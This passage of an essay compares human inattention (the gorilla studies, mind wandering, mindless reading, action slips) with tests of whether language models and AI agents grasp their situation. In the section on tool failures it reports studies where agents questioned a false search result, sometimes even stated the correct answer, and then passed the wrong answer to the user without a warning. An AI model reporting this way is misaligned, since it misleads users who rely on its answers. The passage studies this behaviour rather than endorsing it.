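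An earlier experiment by Becklen and Cervone counts against the idea that viewers saw the gorilla but forgot it before anyone asked. They used a similar film and stopped it for some viewers while the umbrella woman was still halfway across the court. If forgetting were the problem, these viewers should have reported her more often. Only 7% did, compared with about a third of those whose film ran until she had left.

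People can also fail to notice that the person they are talking to has been replaced. In a 1998 experiment by Simons and Daniel Levin, which Simons and Chabris recall, an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different experimenter took the first one's place behind it. Seven of the 15 pedestrians noticed the switch. When the experimenters repeated the test dressed as construction workers, four of 12 noticed.

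A pedestrian who carried on giving directions was wrong about who was standing in front of him, but he was right that a stranger was lost, wanted to reach a certain building and was waiting for an answer. Those facts determined what he should do. The gorilla mattered even less to the viewers' task, because it did not touch the ball or change the count. It gave a viewer no reason to stop counting, so her unchanged behaviour is little evidence of what she understood. The experimenters learned something from her only because they also asked what she had seen.

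But people also miss things that do matter to their task. *Inattentional blindness*, failing to see something visible because one's attention is elsewhere, happens at work too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard.

In 2013 Drew, Vo and Wolfe tried a version of the gorilla experiment on 24 experienced radiologists. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each searched five chest scans, of 100 to 500 images each, for small growths called nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked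 straight at it. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so the radiologists, like the people watching the white team, were looking for something of the opposite shade. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices in the same study noticed the gorilla, so the radiologists' training may have helped slightly.

### Saying no and guessing right

All these studies relied on what people said they had noticed. For decades most researchers assumed that people who said they hadn't noticed the object had not seen it at all. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in five experiments with more than 25,000 people.

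In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side of the screen for a fifth of a second. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and 107 of 374 said no. They then told everyone that there had been a line and asked them to say or guess whether it was on the left or the right. Of the 107 who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

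We would expect this figure if about 27% of the deniers knew the side and the rest guessed, because half of the remaining 73% would be right by luck. We would also expect it if all of them had a faint impression that was often wrong. Nartker and colleagues prefer the second kind of explanation, in which awareness comes in degrees. In a larger experiment, they asked people how confident they were that they had noticed nothing. As a group, even the 204 who were highly confident did better than chance.

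They also asked why people would say no if they had picked something up. Participants might doubt what they saw, or fear that admitting it would suggest they had neglected the task. To measure this caution, the researchers showed some participants no extra object and asked them the same question. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such answers, then separates how well people can tell the two cases apart from how readily they say yes:

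- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- caution: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the proportion who say yes when the object was there, *F* is the proportion who say yes when it was not, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A *c* of zero means people lean neither way, and a positive *c* means they lean towards no. In the fifth experiment *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073, which gives a *d′* of about 2.0 and a *c* of 0.45. On this model, if people with the same sensitivity had leaned neither way, 84% of those shown the object would have reported it, and so would 16% of those not shown it. Caution therefore accounts for almost half of the 29% who denied noticing the object.

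This casts some doubt on one of the older results. Simons and Chabris asked four increasingly pointed questions, and of the viewers who reported nothing when asked the first, only one mentioned the intruder when asked a later one. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that the others had nothing to report. Nartker and colleagues point out that people may be unwilling to take back an answer they have just given, so repeated yes-or-no questions can produce the same cautious answer again.

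People sometimes retained very little information. In the fifth experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while participants counted how often some squares bounced off the walls. Those who denied noticing the shape had a *d′* of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape, which correspond to about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no preference between the two answers. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on. All of these results describe groups, so an individual who denied seeing the line and then chose the correct side may have been lucky.

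A tester therefore can't conclude that a person failed to register something just because she didn't report it. Nor can the tester conclude that she understood something because she registered it. Someone who picks the left side when pressed may not know that a line appeared there, let alone why. Nartker and colleagues tentatively think that such people were dimly aware of the line, but acknowledge that unconscious processing could also explain the results. The two explanations differ about what people experienced. On both, people took in some information about the line, but it didn't affect what they said until someone asked the right question.

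### Altering a familiar story

A language model may answer a well-known problem correctly because the answer was in its training data. One way to check is to change the problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Researchers have done this mostly with false-belief stories, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. To pass, the child has to say that John will look in the basket. These stories test whether the subject understands a character's situation rather than its own, but the method would work for either.

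In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the best language models did about as well on such stories as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a detail in each story that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model correctly predicted that Sam would believe it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%, and it did much the same when he said that Sam could not read. In another story, Mark moves a cat out of a basket. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%.

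Ullman first reported that the transparent bag also misled the model about which snack Sam was delighted to have found. He later discovered that his prompt contained an accidental double space, which should have made no difference. With a single space, the model favoured popcorn, the correct answer.

By 2026 models were much less likely to make mistakes when a story was altered in this way. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations, in case the originals had entered the models' training data. They gave the stories to four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude. Each model could earn two points per alteration, so the four together could earn eight points on each one.

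| Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer (Ullman) | Points for the four newer models, out of 8 (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 7.5 |
| The character cannot read | 98% | 6.5 |
| A trusted friend has revealed the contents | 97% | 7.5 |
| The character filled and labelled the container | 87% | 7 |
| The box and basket are transparent | 94% | 1 |
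| The object is on the container, not in it | 97% | 0 |
| Someone has told the character about the move | 97% | 8 |

The models did well on five alterations and very badly on two. In one of the hard stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and, while he is out, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But Adu should be able to see the flower as soon as he walks in. Claude seems to have recognised the type of story and given the usual answer.

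de Haan and colleagues disagree. They argue that recognising the type would not explain why the models succeeded with so many other changes, and that these two changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The first point is a good one. The second is less convincing, because GPT-5 can follow some changes of position. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test in which the containers themselves moved, and GPT-5 put almost 100% on the correct one. GPT-4o sometimes chose whichever container now stood in the old place. It is also not absurd to say that someone will go to the place where he left a thing, and a story has to make it clear that he looks round first.

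The better models can also use a character's false belief to achieve a goal. The false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) required planning and action, not just answering a question. GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ reliably from them. So the old failures with popcorn and cats are a poor guide to what newer models can follow, though the flower example shows that a high score can hide a consistent gap.

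### When a tool returns the wrong answer

A tester can change an AI agent's situation partway through a task. Kraishan (2026) did this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* by interfering with the tools that agents use. He gave six models 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a trading platform. At a chosen step, the tool timed out, disappeared, rejected the name of an input, or returned a result that looked normal but was wrong, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Later calls to the tool worked properly, except that a missing tool stayed missing.

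Another model then read the tool's result and what the agent said next, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool gave an explicit error message, 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when the call had succeeded. The last figure is the false-alarm rate, like the one Nartker's team measured in participants to whom they showed no object. It gives a *d′* of about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for wrong values, so the agents were noticing some of the wrong values rather than flagging results at random.

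Kraishan measured separately whether models noticed a fault and whether they changed what they did next. Reasoning versions of the models treated a fault as a problem less often than ordinary versions did, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They were no more likely than the ordinary versions to finish the task as they would have without the fault. So an agent that tries something different after a fault hasn't necessarily recognised it, just as Ann's return to the building did not show that she had heard the all-clear.

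Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, looked at whether a false result reached the agent's final answer. They tested 14 models with web search, a code-running tool and a second model that summarised documents. When they rewrote search results to include a plausible wrong answer, the agents adopted it 68.0% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which they tested on fewer questions, adopted the wrong answer about half the time.

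Adopting a search result is often sensible, because searches are meant to supply missing information. Adoption is more telling when a model had already answered the question correctly without searching, and in those cases the 14 models still adopted the wrong answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all of them had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the false result was an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, so the models were not accepting whatever the tool returned.

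Yang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning where it was available. Some agents questioned the search result, and even stated the right answer, before giving the user the wrong one without a warning. A tester who saw only the final answer would conclude that these agents had noticed nothing. Kraishan's figures have a similar weakness, because they count an agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it as having missed it. Judging what an agent noticed from its words is also less reliable than checking its answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agreement between two AI judges was 0.58 when they sorted agents' behaviour into types and 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the truth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

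It is unclear whether telling an agent to be careful helps. Kraishan added a line asking two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but the models noticed no more of the wrong values (59.6%, against 60.6% without the line). Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify results reduced adoption with all three tools. The two studies used different instructions and tasks, and an agent might need to be told what to do about a conflict as well as to look for one.

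Besides false tool results, a test can include a change of date, as in the resumed conversations in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, or an instruction that stops applying. Suppose a manager tells an agent to hold all orders until the stocktake is over, and the agent later reads an email mentioning that the stocktake finished on Friday. An agent that understands why it is waiting should release the orders, or at least ask. For comparison, the tester would need a second email that mentions the stocktake without saying it is over, because an agent that releases the orders at any mention of the stocktake has not understood the instruction.

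Agents occasionally comment on an oddity that nobody asked them about. In March 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic described a test in which engineers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents on other subjects, then asked Claude 3 Opus a question that the sentence answered. The model found the sentence and added that it seemed out of place and might be a joke or a test of whether the model was paying attention. The story attracted a lot of interest, but it is an anecdote, and we can't tell from it how often the model made such comments or whether it would have made them about unaltered documents.

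### What a missed change shows

Missing one change shows where a subject's attention was, but shows little about how well the subject understands everything else. Simons and Chabris found only a slight relationship between noticing the intruder and miscounting the passes (an average correlation of 0.15), so the people who missed it were generally following the game. Viewers assigned to the white team presumably understood basketball and gorillas as well as those assigned to the black team, but half as many noticed. A person can also miss a change because her mind has wandered from the task, and a single "no" doesn't distinguish that from close attention to the ball.

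In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a film he made in 2010 for viewers who already knew to expect the gorilla. They saw it, but missed other unexpected events while they were watching for it.

Something similar seems to be true of AI agents, if "attention" just means which information affects what they do. Kraishan concludes that agents watch for error messages more than they examine the content of results. But after receiving a wrong value, agents left the files or accounts in the expected state 60.4% of the time, about as often as two runs without a fault agreed with each other (63.3%). Many agents kept to the task without noticing the false number, although they might then have passed it on to the user.

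Ullman argues that some failures should count for more than this. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it memorised the others rather than award it 99%. His objection is fair when the failure persists after the tester has drawn attention to the relevant fact. GPT-3.5 went on choosing the wrong container even when the story said that John looked carefully round the room. By contrast, everyone who watched an earlier version of the basketball film without counting saw the umbrella woman.

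A tester who finds a failure should therefore point to the change and try again. de Haan and colleagues told Claude, with its reasoning switched off, about Jake, who puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When they asked only "Why?", it replied that Jake would believe the box held toys, because he had just put them there and written the label himself. The question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong, but it did not supply the reason, and Claude already had the information to work that out when it first answered.

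## Whether ordinary human understanding is constant

Healthy adults might actively understand their situation whenever they are awake. Or they might do so only at moments, such as when something surprises them or somebody asks, and rely on habit in between. If people understand their situation only some of the time, it would be odd to fault an AI system for doing the same.

A person can actively understand something without thinking about it. During the drill, Carol might plan her dinner on the way downstairs and still take her time because she knows there is no fire. To show that her understanding had lapsed, a tester would have to catch her doing something that made sense only if she had lost track of the fact that it was a drill. Researchers have mostly used the easier method of asking people what they were thinking about, so much of the evidence is only indirect.

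### Asking at random moments

The best-known figure for how often people's minds wander comes from Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*. They used an iPhone app that contacted volunteers at random times during their waking hours. It asked how they were feeling, which of 22 listed activities they were doing, and "Are you thinking about something other than what you're currently doing?" The 2,250 adults answered yes to this last question 46.9% of the time, and at least 30% of the time during every activity except making love.

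The volunteers had signed up on the project's website, so they may not be typical, and each gave only about eight answers on average. A more serious objection, from Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018) in *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, is that a yes-or-no question forces someone who is half listening to a lecture to answer one way or the other. The figure therefore may not show that people spend almost half their waking lives with their minds elsewhere, as researchers and journalists had taken it to mean.

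To see how much this mattered, Seli and colleagues sent students ten prompts a day for a week. One group of 108 said yes or no to the statement that their mind had wandered to something other than what they were doing, and they said yes 40% of the time. Another group of 107 chose from five answers. Subtracting the cumulative totals that Seli and colleagues report gives these shares:

| At the time of the beep, my mind was… | Share of replies |
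|---|---|
| completely focused on what I was doing | 40% |
| mostly focused on what I was doing | 23% |
| focused both on that and on something else | 16% |
| mostly focused on something else | 9% |
| completely focused on something else | 12% |

Depending on how much inattention counts as mind-wandering, these students' minds were wandering 60%, 37%, 21% or 12% of the time. The 37% figure is close to the 40% in the yes-or-no group, so people probably say yes when at least half their attention is elsewhere. If Killingsworth and Gilbert's volunteers did the same, the 46.9% included many moments when they were still partly attending to what they were doing. Seli and colleagues doubt that any single figure is very informative. They also suspect that people can't report on an instant and instead summarise the last few moments, in which their attention may have switched back and forth several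 times.

Later estimates vary for similar reasons. Zanesco, Van Dam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance*, give 30% to 50% as the common range. In *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)*, people prompted six times a day for a week were off task 33.6% of the time. In *Long-term dynamics of mind wandering*, 28 people could also answer that they had no task to attend to. They were focused on a task 62% of the time, wandering from one 18% of the time, and letting their thoughts drift without a task another 18%, so about half of their mind wandering happened when they had no task to neglect. Rates also differ greatly between individuals, ranging from 16% to 82% in a laboratory experiment described in *Predicting task-general mind-wandering with EEG*.

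These figures don't measure how often people lose their grasp of their situation, because a person can be off task and still understand it. *Are the correlates of mind wandering consistent across younger and older adults?* (2026) lists the answers that participants could choose between in three of its tasks. Thoughts about the task or one's own performance counted as on task, and everything else counted as mind wandering, including thoughts about one's physical or emotional state and about events in the testing room. This classification makes sense in a study of concentration, but a participant who notices that her back hurts, that the room is cold and that the experimenter should return in ten minutes counts as mind wandering even though she is thinking about her own situation. A participant too absorbed in the task to notice that the building was being evacuated would count as on task.

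In *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, the philosophers Thompson and Irving raise a different objection to equating mind wandering with thought unrelated to the task. They argue that a person's mind can wander while she is thinking about the task, and that she can think about something else without her mind wandering. Carol might be doing the latter when she plans her dinner on the stairs, if she is working through the recipe in order.

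Killingsworth and Gilbert's volunteers also knew what they were doing when their phones prompted them. They chose "other" from the list of activities in only 6.7% of samples, and nothing suggests that they were often unsure what they were doing. Whatever they had been thinking about, they could identify at least this part of their situation within seconds. Mind wandering may not hurt performance much either. In the EEG study, participants searching for a target on a screen were right 95% of the time just before they reported mind wandering and 97% of the time when they were on task.

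### Reading without taking it in

Reading is a better test, because a reader who isn't following the text misses something definite. Most people have reached the bottom of a page and realised they have no idea what it said, although their eyes moved over every line. Psychologists call this mindless reading. In a 2004 study by Schooler, Reichle and Halpern, quoted in PsyBlog's *How Much Do You ‘Zone Out’ While Reading?*, participants caught themselves doing it about 5.4 times in 45 minutes.

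Readers can report only the lapses they notice, so a low count could mean either that they rarely drift off or that they often fail to notice. Researchers therefore also interrupt them at random and ask whether they were following. *Going AWOL in the Brain* describes a study in which participants said whether they had "tuned out", knowing that their minds were wandering, or "zoned out", not knowing it until they were asked. Earlier work had found that alcohol sharply reduces the number of lapses people notice themselves relative to the number found by random questioning, so a drinker who reported few lapses might be missing more of them.

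Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, used both methods on four students. The students read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* in hour-long sessions while a machine tracked their eye movements. They pressed a key whenever they noticed that they had zoned out, and every two to four minutes a prompt asked whether they were zoning out. Each student noticed between 8 and 36 lapses over the whole novel. At about 9% of the prompts, they were zoning out and had not reported it. Even so, they answered 81% of the comprehension questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%.

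The students' eyes moved differently during lapses. Attentive readers spend longer on long words and rare ones. Before a reported lapse, the students' eyes generally rested longer on words, but each word's length and rarity had less effect. The difference sometimes extended over the two minutes before the lapse came to light. Because their eye movements had changed before anybody asked, this suggests that people don't say they zoned out just because a researcher has raised the possibility.

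The averages cover only four readers and hide some odd combinations of results. The student who noticed their own lapses least often (8 times) was also found to be inattentive at the most prompts (20 of 148), as one would expect of someone who seldom notices lapses. But this student also had the highest comprehension score, 89.5%. Perhaps the lapses came in passages that did not matter much, or the student could reconstruct a missed paragraph from the next one.

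One can avoid relying on readers' reports by putting nonsense into the text. In *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012) asked people to read easy passages and indicate whenever the text stopped making sense. Some passages contained an invented word, a misplaced word, or a statement that contradicted common knowledge. In others, two neighbouring sentences made sense separately but contradicted each other. A reader can detect an invented word just by recognising words, but has to combine the meanings of two sentences to detect a contradiction between neighbouring sentences.

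Readers missed errors of meaning more often than errors in individual words. Contradictions may simply be harder to spot, even for someone who is paying attention. But before a missed error, the properties of the text also affected readers' eye movements less, to varying degrees, and the time they spent on individual words predicted five seconds in advance that they would miss an invented word. Schad and colleagues conclude that inattention has levels. In a deep lapse, a reader hardly processes the words, while in a weak one she processes them but doesn't combine their meanings. This agrees with the middle answers in Seli's experiment. A tester who checks only whether a reader recognises the words could therefore wrongly conclude that she is following the story.

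The readers had been told to look for errors, which probably made them more attentive than usual, so such tests may underestimate how often people read mindlessly at home. Training can apparently change how often this happens too. In *Meditation Training Influences Mind Wandering and Mindless Reading* (Zanesco, King and colleagues, 2016), people read a children's story that occasionally turned into gibberish, and the researchers counted how many words they read before noticing. After meditation retreats of one to three months, participants read less mindlessly and reported less mind wandering. Only the shorter retreat had a comparison group tested over the same period. All the participants already meditated, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other people.

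A student who has read a paragraph of Austen without taking it in still knows that she is in a laboratory with her chin on a rest, earning $7 an hour. The studies show that people can keep up the outward behaviour of a skilled activity without the comprehension it normally involves, and that they often don't notice, but not that they lose track of where they are or why.

### The parcel on the passenger seat

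Everyday errors come closer to that. Suppose Bill has promised to post a parcel on his way home. He should turn left at a roundabout, but he goes straight on, as he usually does, and gets home with the parcel still in the car. Psychologists call this an action slip. In 1981 Donald Norman distinguished slips, in which a person does something he did not intend, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Bill would have made a mistake if he had thought the post office was in his street. Norman called slips like Bill's capture errors, because a familiar sequence of actions takes over from a less familiar one that begins the same way. William James had already described absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed.

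In the 1970s, James Reason asked 35 volunteers to keep a diary of their slips for two weeks. They recorded more than 400, a little under one a day each. He regarded slips as a drawback of being able to do familiar things automatically. We can't convert his count into a proportion of waking time, and it includes only the slips that the volunteers noticed.

A more basic difficulty is that a slip occurs only when habit and intention require different actions. On an ordinary evening, Bill drives straight on at the roundabout because that is the way home. He may be just as inattentive as he was on the day of the parcel, but nobody can tell, because habit takes him to the right place. As in the case of Ann on the stairs, the problem is that errors reveal only some of the periods in which habit is in control.

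Bill responded to his surroundings on the evening he forgot the parcel. He stopped at a red light, slowed down for a cyclist and took the correct exit for his own street. If the road had been closed, he would have found another route. He overlooked only the errand, though he could have explained it in full if a passenger had asked. He had an active understanding of the road and only a standing understanding of why he had left work early.

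The question "Do people have an active understanding of their situation all the time?" is poorly framed because a situation has many parts, and a person who has lost track of one is usually responding sensibly to several others. A healthy adult who is awake plausibly has an active understanding of some of her circumstances nearly all the time, but she is very unlikely to always have one of everything that matters to what she should do, given the lapses that Reason's volunteers recorded.

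### People who are not concentrating

*Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (Constantin, 2019) makes the bolder claim stated in its title. Sarah Constantin wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. The samples OpenAI published looked entirely normal to her when she skimmed them, and one about unicorns had the tone of a real press release. When she read it more carefully, she saw that it described the unicorns' distinctive horn and then, in the next sentence, said they had four horns. Another sample wrongly gave the volume of a human brain as about one and a half cubic centimetres.

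Constantin concluded that OpenAI had "achieved the ability to pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". (In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.) She argues that a skimming reader who accepts nonsense in the right style is responding to the style without checking the sense. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that much human talk also consists of words that usually go together, with no deeper structure behind them. Constantin therefore argues that a person who is not concentrating is probably doing something very similar to what the machine does.

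Constantin is right that skimming readers miss absurdities, and Schad's experiment is better evidence for this than her own impressions of samples that OpenAI had selected. The experiment shows that people can read fluently without checking whether a text makes sense, but not that they are unable to check. Constantin noticed the extra horns as soon as she concentrated, without learning anything new about unicorns. Her title is defensible if "not general intelligences" means that people who aren't concentrating aren't using their general intelligence at the time, but her own experience is evidence against the reading that they have none.

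She also mentions acquaintances who could find nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look. This is a different kind of evidence, because being asked should have made them pay attention. They may have been unable to see the flaws, or they may not have cared enough to look carefully. To find out, one could show them the two sentences about horns and ask how many each animal had.

Some inattention is also sensible. Constantin noticed that a sample about Spanish history, which she read with interest, was absurd, but she stopped paying attention to one about video games, which don't interest her. A reader of an ordinary press release can usually assume that the writer knew how many horns the animal had. Someone who skims a long article on that assumption, because she has little time and doesn't need the details, may understand her situation quite well. Machine-written text made the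 assumption less safe. Constantin therefore recommends that people who don't understand a passage treat themselves as if they had never read it. This is good advice for readers who realise that they haven't understood, but the students whom Reichle's prompts caught had not realised it.

Several readers of the essay disputed Constantin's related claim that one can't tell from casual conversation how well somebody reasons, and she conceded that she had probably assumed her experience was more universal than it is. She wrote in 2019 that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond machine learning. Reasoning models like those de Haan and colleagues tested can now do some careful reasoning, so a comparison between an inattentive person and a language model can no longer assume that only people reason carefully.

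### Having an ability and using it

People respond quickly when prompted but often fail to use what they know unprompted. One could say that their understanding is constant and only their use of it varies. A woman who speaks Portuguese does not stop knowing it when she falls asleep. On this interpretation, Bill understood his errand throughout the drive, since a single question would have made him turn round.

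Alternatively, one could say that only the active state is understanding, and that the inactive state is a readiness to understand. This is the natural view for anyone who has to rely on Bill, because the person waiting for the parcel gains nothing from the fact that he could have explained the errand. Similarly, an airline cares whether a pilot's knowledge of her altitude is affecting how she flies, not just whether she would give the right figure if a researcher froze the simulator.

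This is partly a choice of words, which the terms "standing" and "active" let us avoid. But new terms don't solve a problem with the first interpretation, which is that almost anybody can understand almost anything after enough prompting. "Have you forgotten something?" would leave Bill to remember the parcel for himself, whereas "You promised to post that parcel, and the post office closes at six" would inform even a driver who had never heard of the errand. A correct answer is evidence of standing understanding only if the prompt directs the person's attention without supplying what she is supposed to know, and if she could not have worked it out afresh from what is in front of her. It is difficult to rule out that she did so when she can see a parcel with an address on it.

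### Skill without thought

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell disagreed about whether people use concepts when they act skilfully without thinking. If people do, their understanding may continue through long periods without reflection. If they don't, even a person who has a concept of her situation may spend much of the day without using it.

McDowell argued in the 1990s that rational capacities pervade human perception and action. Dreyfus attacked this view in a 2005 address called *Overcoming the Myth of the Mental*. He argued that an expert responds directly to what the situation calls for. A chess master playing at a few seconds a move does not have time to deliberate, and someone leaving a room usually opens the door without thinking about the handle. Thinking can even spoil the performance. Dreyfus's example was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees,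 who started to think about how he threw and could no longer reliably make an easy throw to first base. He could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think.

McDowell replied that Dreyfus had confused using concepts with standing back to reflect. In his view, Knoblauch's trouble shows that monitoring one's own movements can be harmful, but not that Knoblauch used no concepts when he threw well. A player who throws to first base to get the runner out could say what he is doing and why. On McDowell's account, the player uses the concept in the throw itself, even if no sentence about it passes through his mind.

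McDowell and Dreyfus could both accept everything that a film of Knoblauch showed. They differ over how to interpret his answer if somebody stopped him after a good throw and asked what he was doing. McDowell thinks the answer would express knowledge Knoblauch was already acting on. Someone on Dreyfus's side can reply that Knoblauch stopped being absorbed in the game in order to answer, and put into concepts something that had not been conceptual before. People's explanations of their own conduct are unreliable in other cases too, so a fluent answer doesn't settle which view is right.

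It may help to test changes that a habit would not cover. If the umpire calls time as the ball reaches a second baseman, and the baseman holds the ball although the runner is still moving, his response depends on more than the sight of a runner. The same is true if he throws to a different base because that is now the way to win. Evans's idea of recombination suggests the same test, since a player who understands what he is doing should be able to handle similar cases. Dreyfus would answer that experts can tell a great many situations apart without concepts, and it is hard to find a case that is new to a good enough expert. The dispute remains open, but the tester can at least establish how flexible the skill is.

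### The light in the refrigerator

Some philosophers and psychologists worry that people mistakenly believe they are always conscious because they find themselves conscious whenever they check. A child could make the same mistake about a refrigerator light, which is on every time he opens the door. Susan Blackmore had her students ask themselves repeatedly through the day, "Am I conscious now?" The answer is always yes, but a person may also feel that they were less conscious a moment earlier and that the question made the difference. William James compared trying to observe such passing states to trying to turn up the gas quickly enough to see how the darkness looks.

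Blackmore is concerned with experience, but the same difficulty affects understanding whenever a tester relies on questions. If Bill's passenger asks where they are going, Bill will remember the post office and may sincerely say that he knew it all along. He did know it, in the standing sense. But asking him can't reveal whether the errand was already affecting his driving, because the question reminds him of the errand and so makes it affect his driving now.

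Random prompts can catch people whose minds are elsewhere, but they may also influence the results. In *How few and far between?* (Seli, Carriere and colleagues, 2013), people doing a monotonous task reported more mind wandering when the prompts were further apart. Frequent questions may keep bringing people back to the task, or a longer interval may give their minds more time to drift. Mrazek et al. (2014), in *Mindfulness*, report that in at least some tasks, occasional questions about mind wandering do not substantially alter how people behave or perform. This does not establish that people correctly describe the moment before they were asked. *Can research participants comment authoritatively* (2015) reports that people differ in how confident they are in these descriptions, and that the relationship between reported mind wandering and performance varies with their confidence.

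Someone testing for understanding can avoid a problem that Blackmore's students cannot, much as one can tell whether a refrigerator light is on by measuring the current instead of opening the door. Reichle and his colleagues examined eye movements from the two minutes before a prompt, and Schad's readers revealed their lapses by failing to object to nonsense. The parcel in Bill's car is also evidence that doesn't depend on questioning him. Each method looks for an effect that understanding should have had before anyone asks about it. These methods work less well when understanding has no visible effect, as when Bill knows on an ordinary evening that he is going home.

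### One model, several runs

A language model can vary in a different way. For each word or part of a word, the model computes the probabilities of possible continuations, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early choice can affect everything that follows, so two runs that start from the same instructions and documents can end differently. They often did in Kraishan's experiments, even when no tool was faulty.

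Suppose a tester runs ten trials of the agent whose manager told it to hold all orders until the stocktake was over. In each trial, the agent receives the same email, which mentions that the stocktake finished on Friday. In six trials it releases the orders and explains why. In the other four it files the email and continues to wait. Does the agent understand its situation?

Meertens and colleagues distinguish two views of awareness, which lead to different answers. On the capacity view, awareness is a set of abilities that a system has even when it is not exercising them. For example, a person who can draw a house still has that ability when she has no pencil. A system has an ability if it succeeds reliably, and not by coincidence, when it attempts relevant tasks under a range of suitable conditions. On the transient view, awareness is a state that a system is in while it processes and uses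 information about its context in an integrated way. A system can be in that state briefly without having a continuous perspective or even a standing capacity.

On the transient view, the agent was aware of the relevant fact in six runs and apparently not in the other four. Each run is judged separately, so there is no further question about whether the agent was "really" aware overall. On the capacity view, which Meertens and colleagues adopt, the ten results are evidence about a single ability. Six successes with one email do not establish that ability, so the tester should also vary the wording and the reason for the delay. If the agent still succeeds about 60% of the time, it has the ability but is fairly unreliable. Meertens and colleagues treat abilities as a matter of degree and deliberately leave the choice of measures to evaluators.

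On the capacity view, a person or machine that understands can still fail under unsuitable conditions, but this allowance is easy to abuse. Nobody would conclude that Reichle's readers could not understand English because their minds wandered during *Sense and Sensibility*. A developer might similarly blame the four failures on a long inbox or an unlucky choice of words. If the tester accepts such excuses after seeing the results, any failure can be excused. The tester therefore needs to decide before the test which conditions are unsuitable, and a long inbox should not be one of them for an agent whose job is to read email.

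Each of the ten runs starts afresh, with no memory of the others. The four failures are therefore hard to describe as mind wandering, because a run that fails has not necessarily lost an understanding it had earlier. The runs are more like ten copies of Bill leaving work at the same moment, six of whom remember to turn left. "The model understands" can then mean that the model is able to understand emails like this one, or that it understood this email in this run. The two claims also differ for a person, but people rarely confuse them because there is only one Bill and he makes the journey once.

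After a failed run, a tester can ask the agent, "Why are the orders still on hold?" If the agent answers that the stocktake is over and the orders should have gone out, it could use the information when prompted. If it repeats that the stocktake is still in progress, it had not connected the email with the instruction, at least not in a way this question could reveal. But the question itself may prompt the agent to make the connection for the first time, which is the refrigerator problem again.

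With a model, however, the tester can copy the run just before asking the question. One copy receives the question and the other continues without it. The first shows what the agent can work out when prompted, and the second shows what it does if nobody intervenes. If random choices might affect the result, the tester can repeat both continuations many times. Nobody can do this with Bill, because once his passenger has mentioned the post office, the tester can't observe what he would have done otherwise.

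## Patients whose responses come and go

When doctors re-examine patients whose understanding is in doubt, they often get a different result. They have also found patients who talk and act normally without knowing what is going on, and others who seem to take in nothing but can follow an instruction.

### Lucid in the morning

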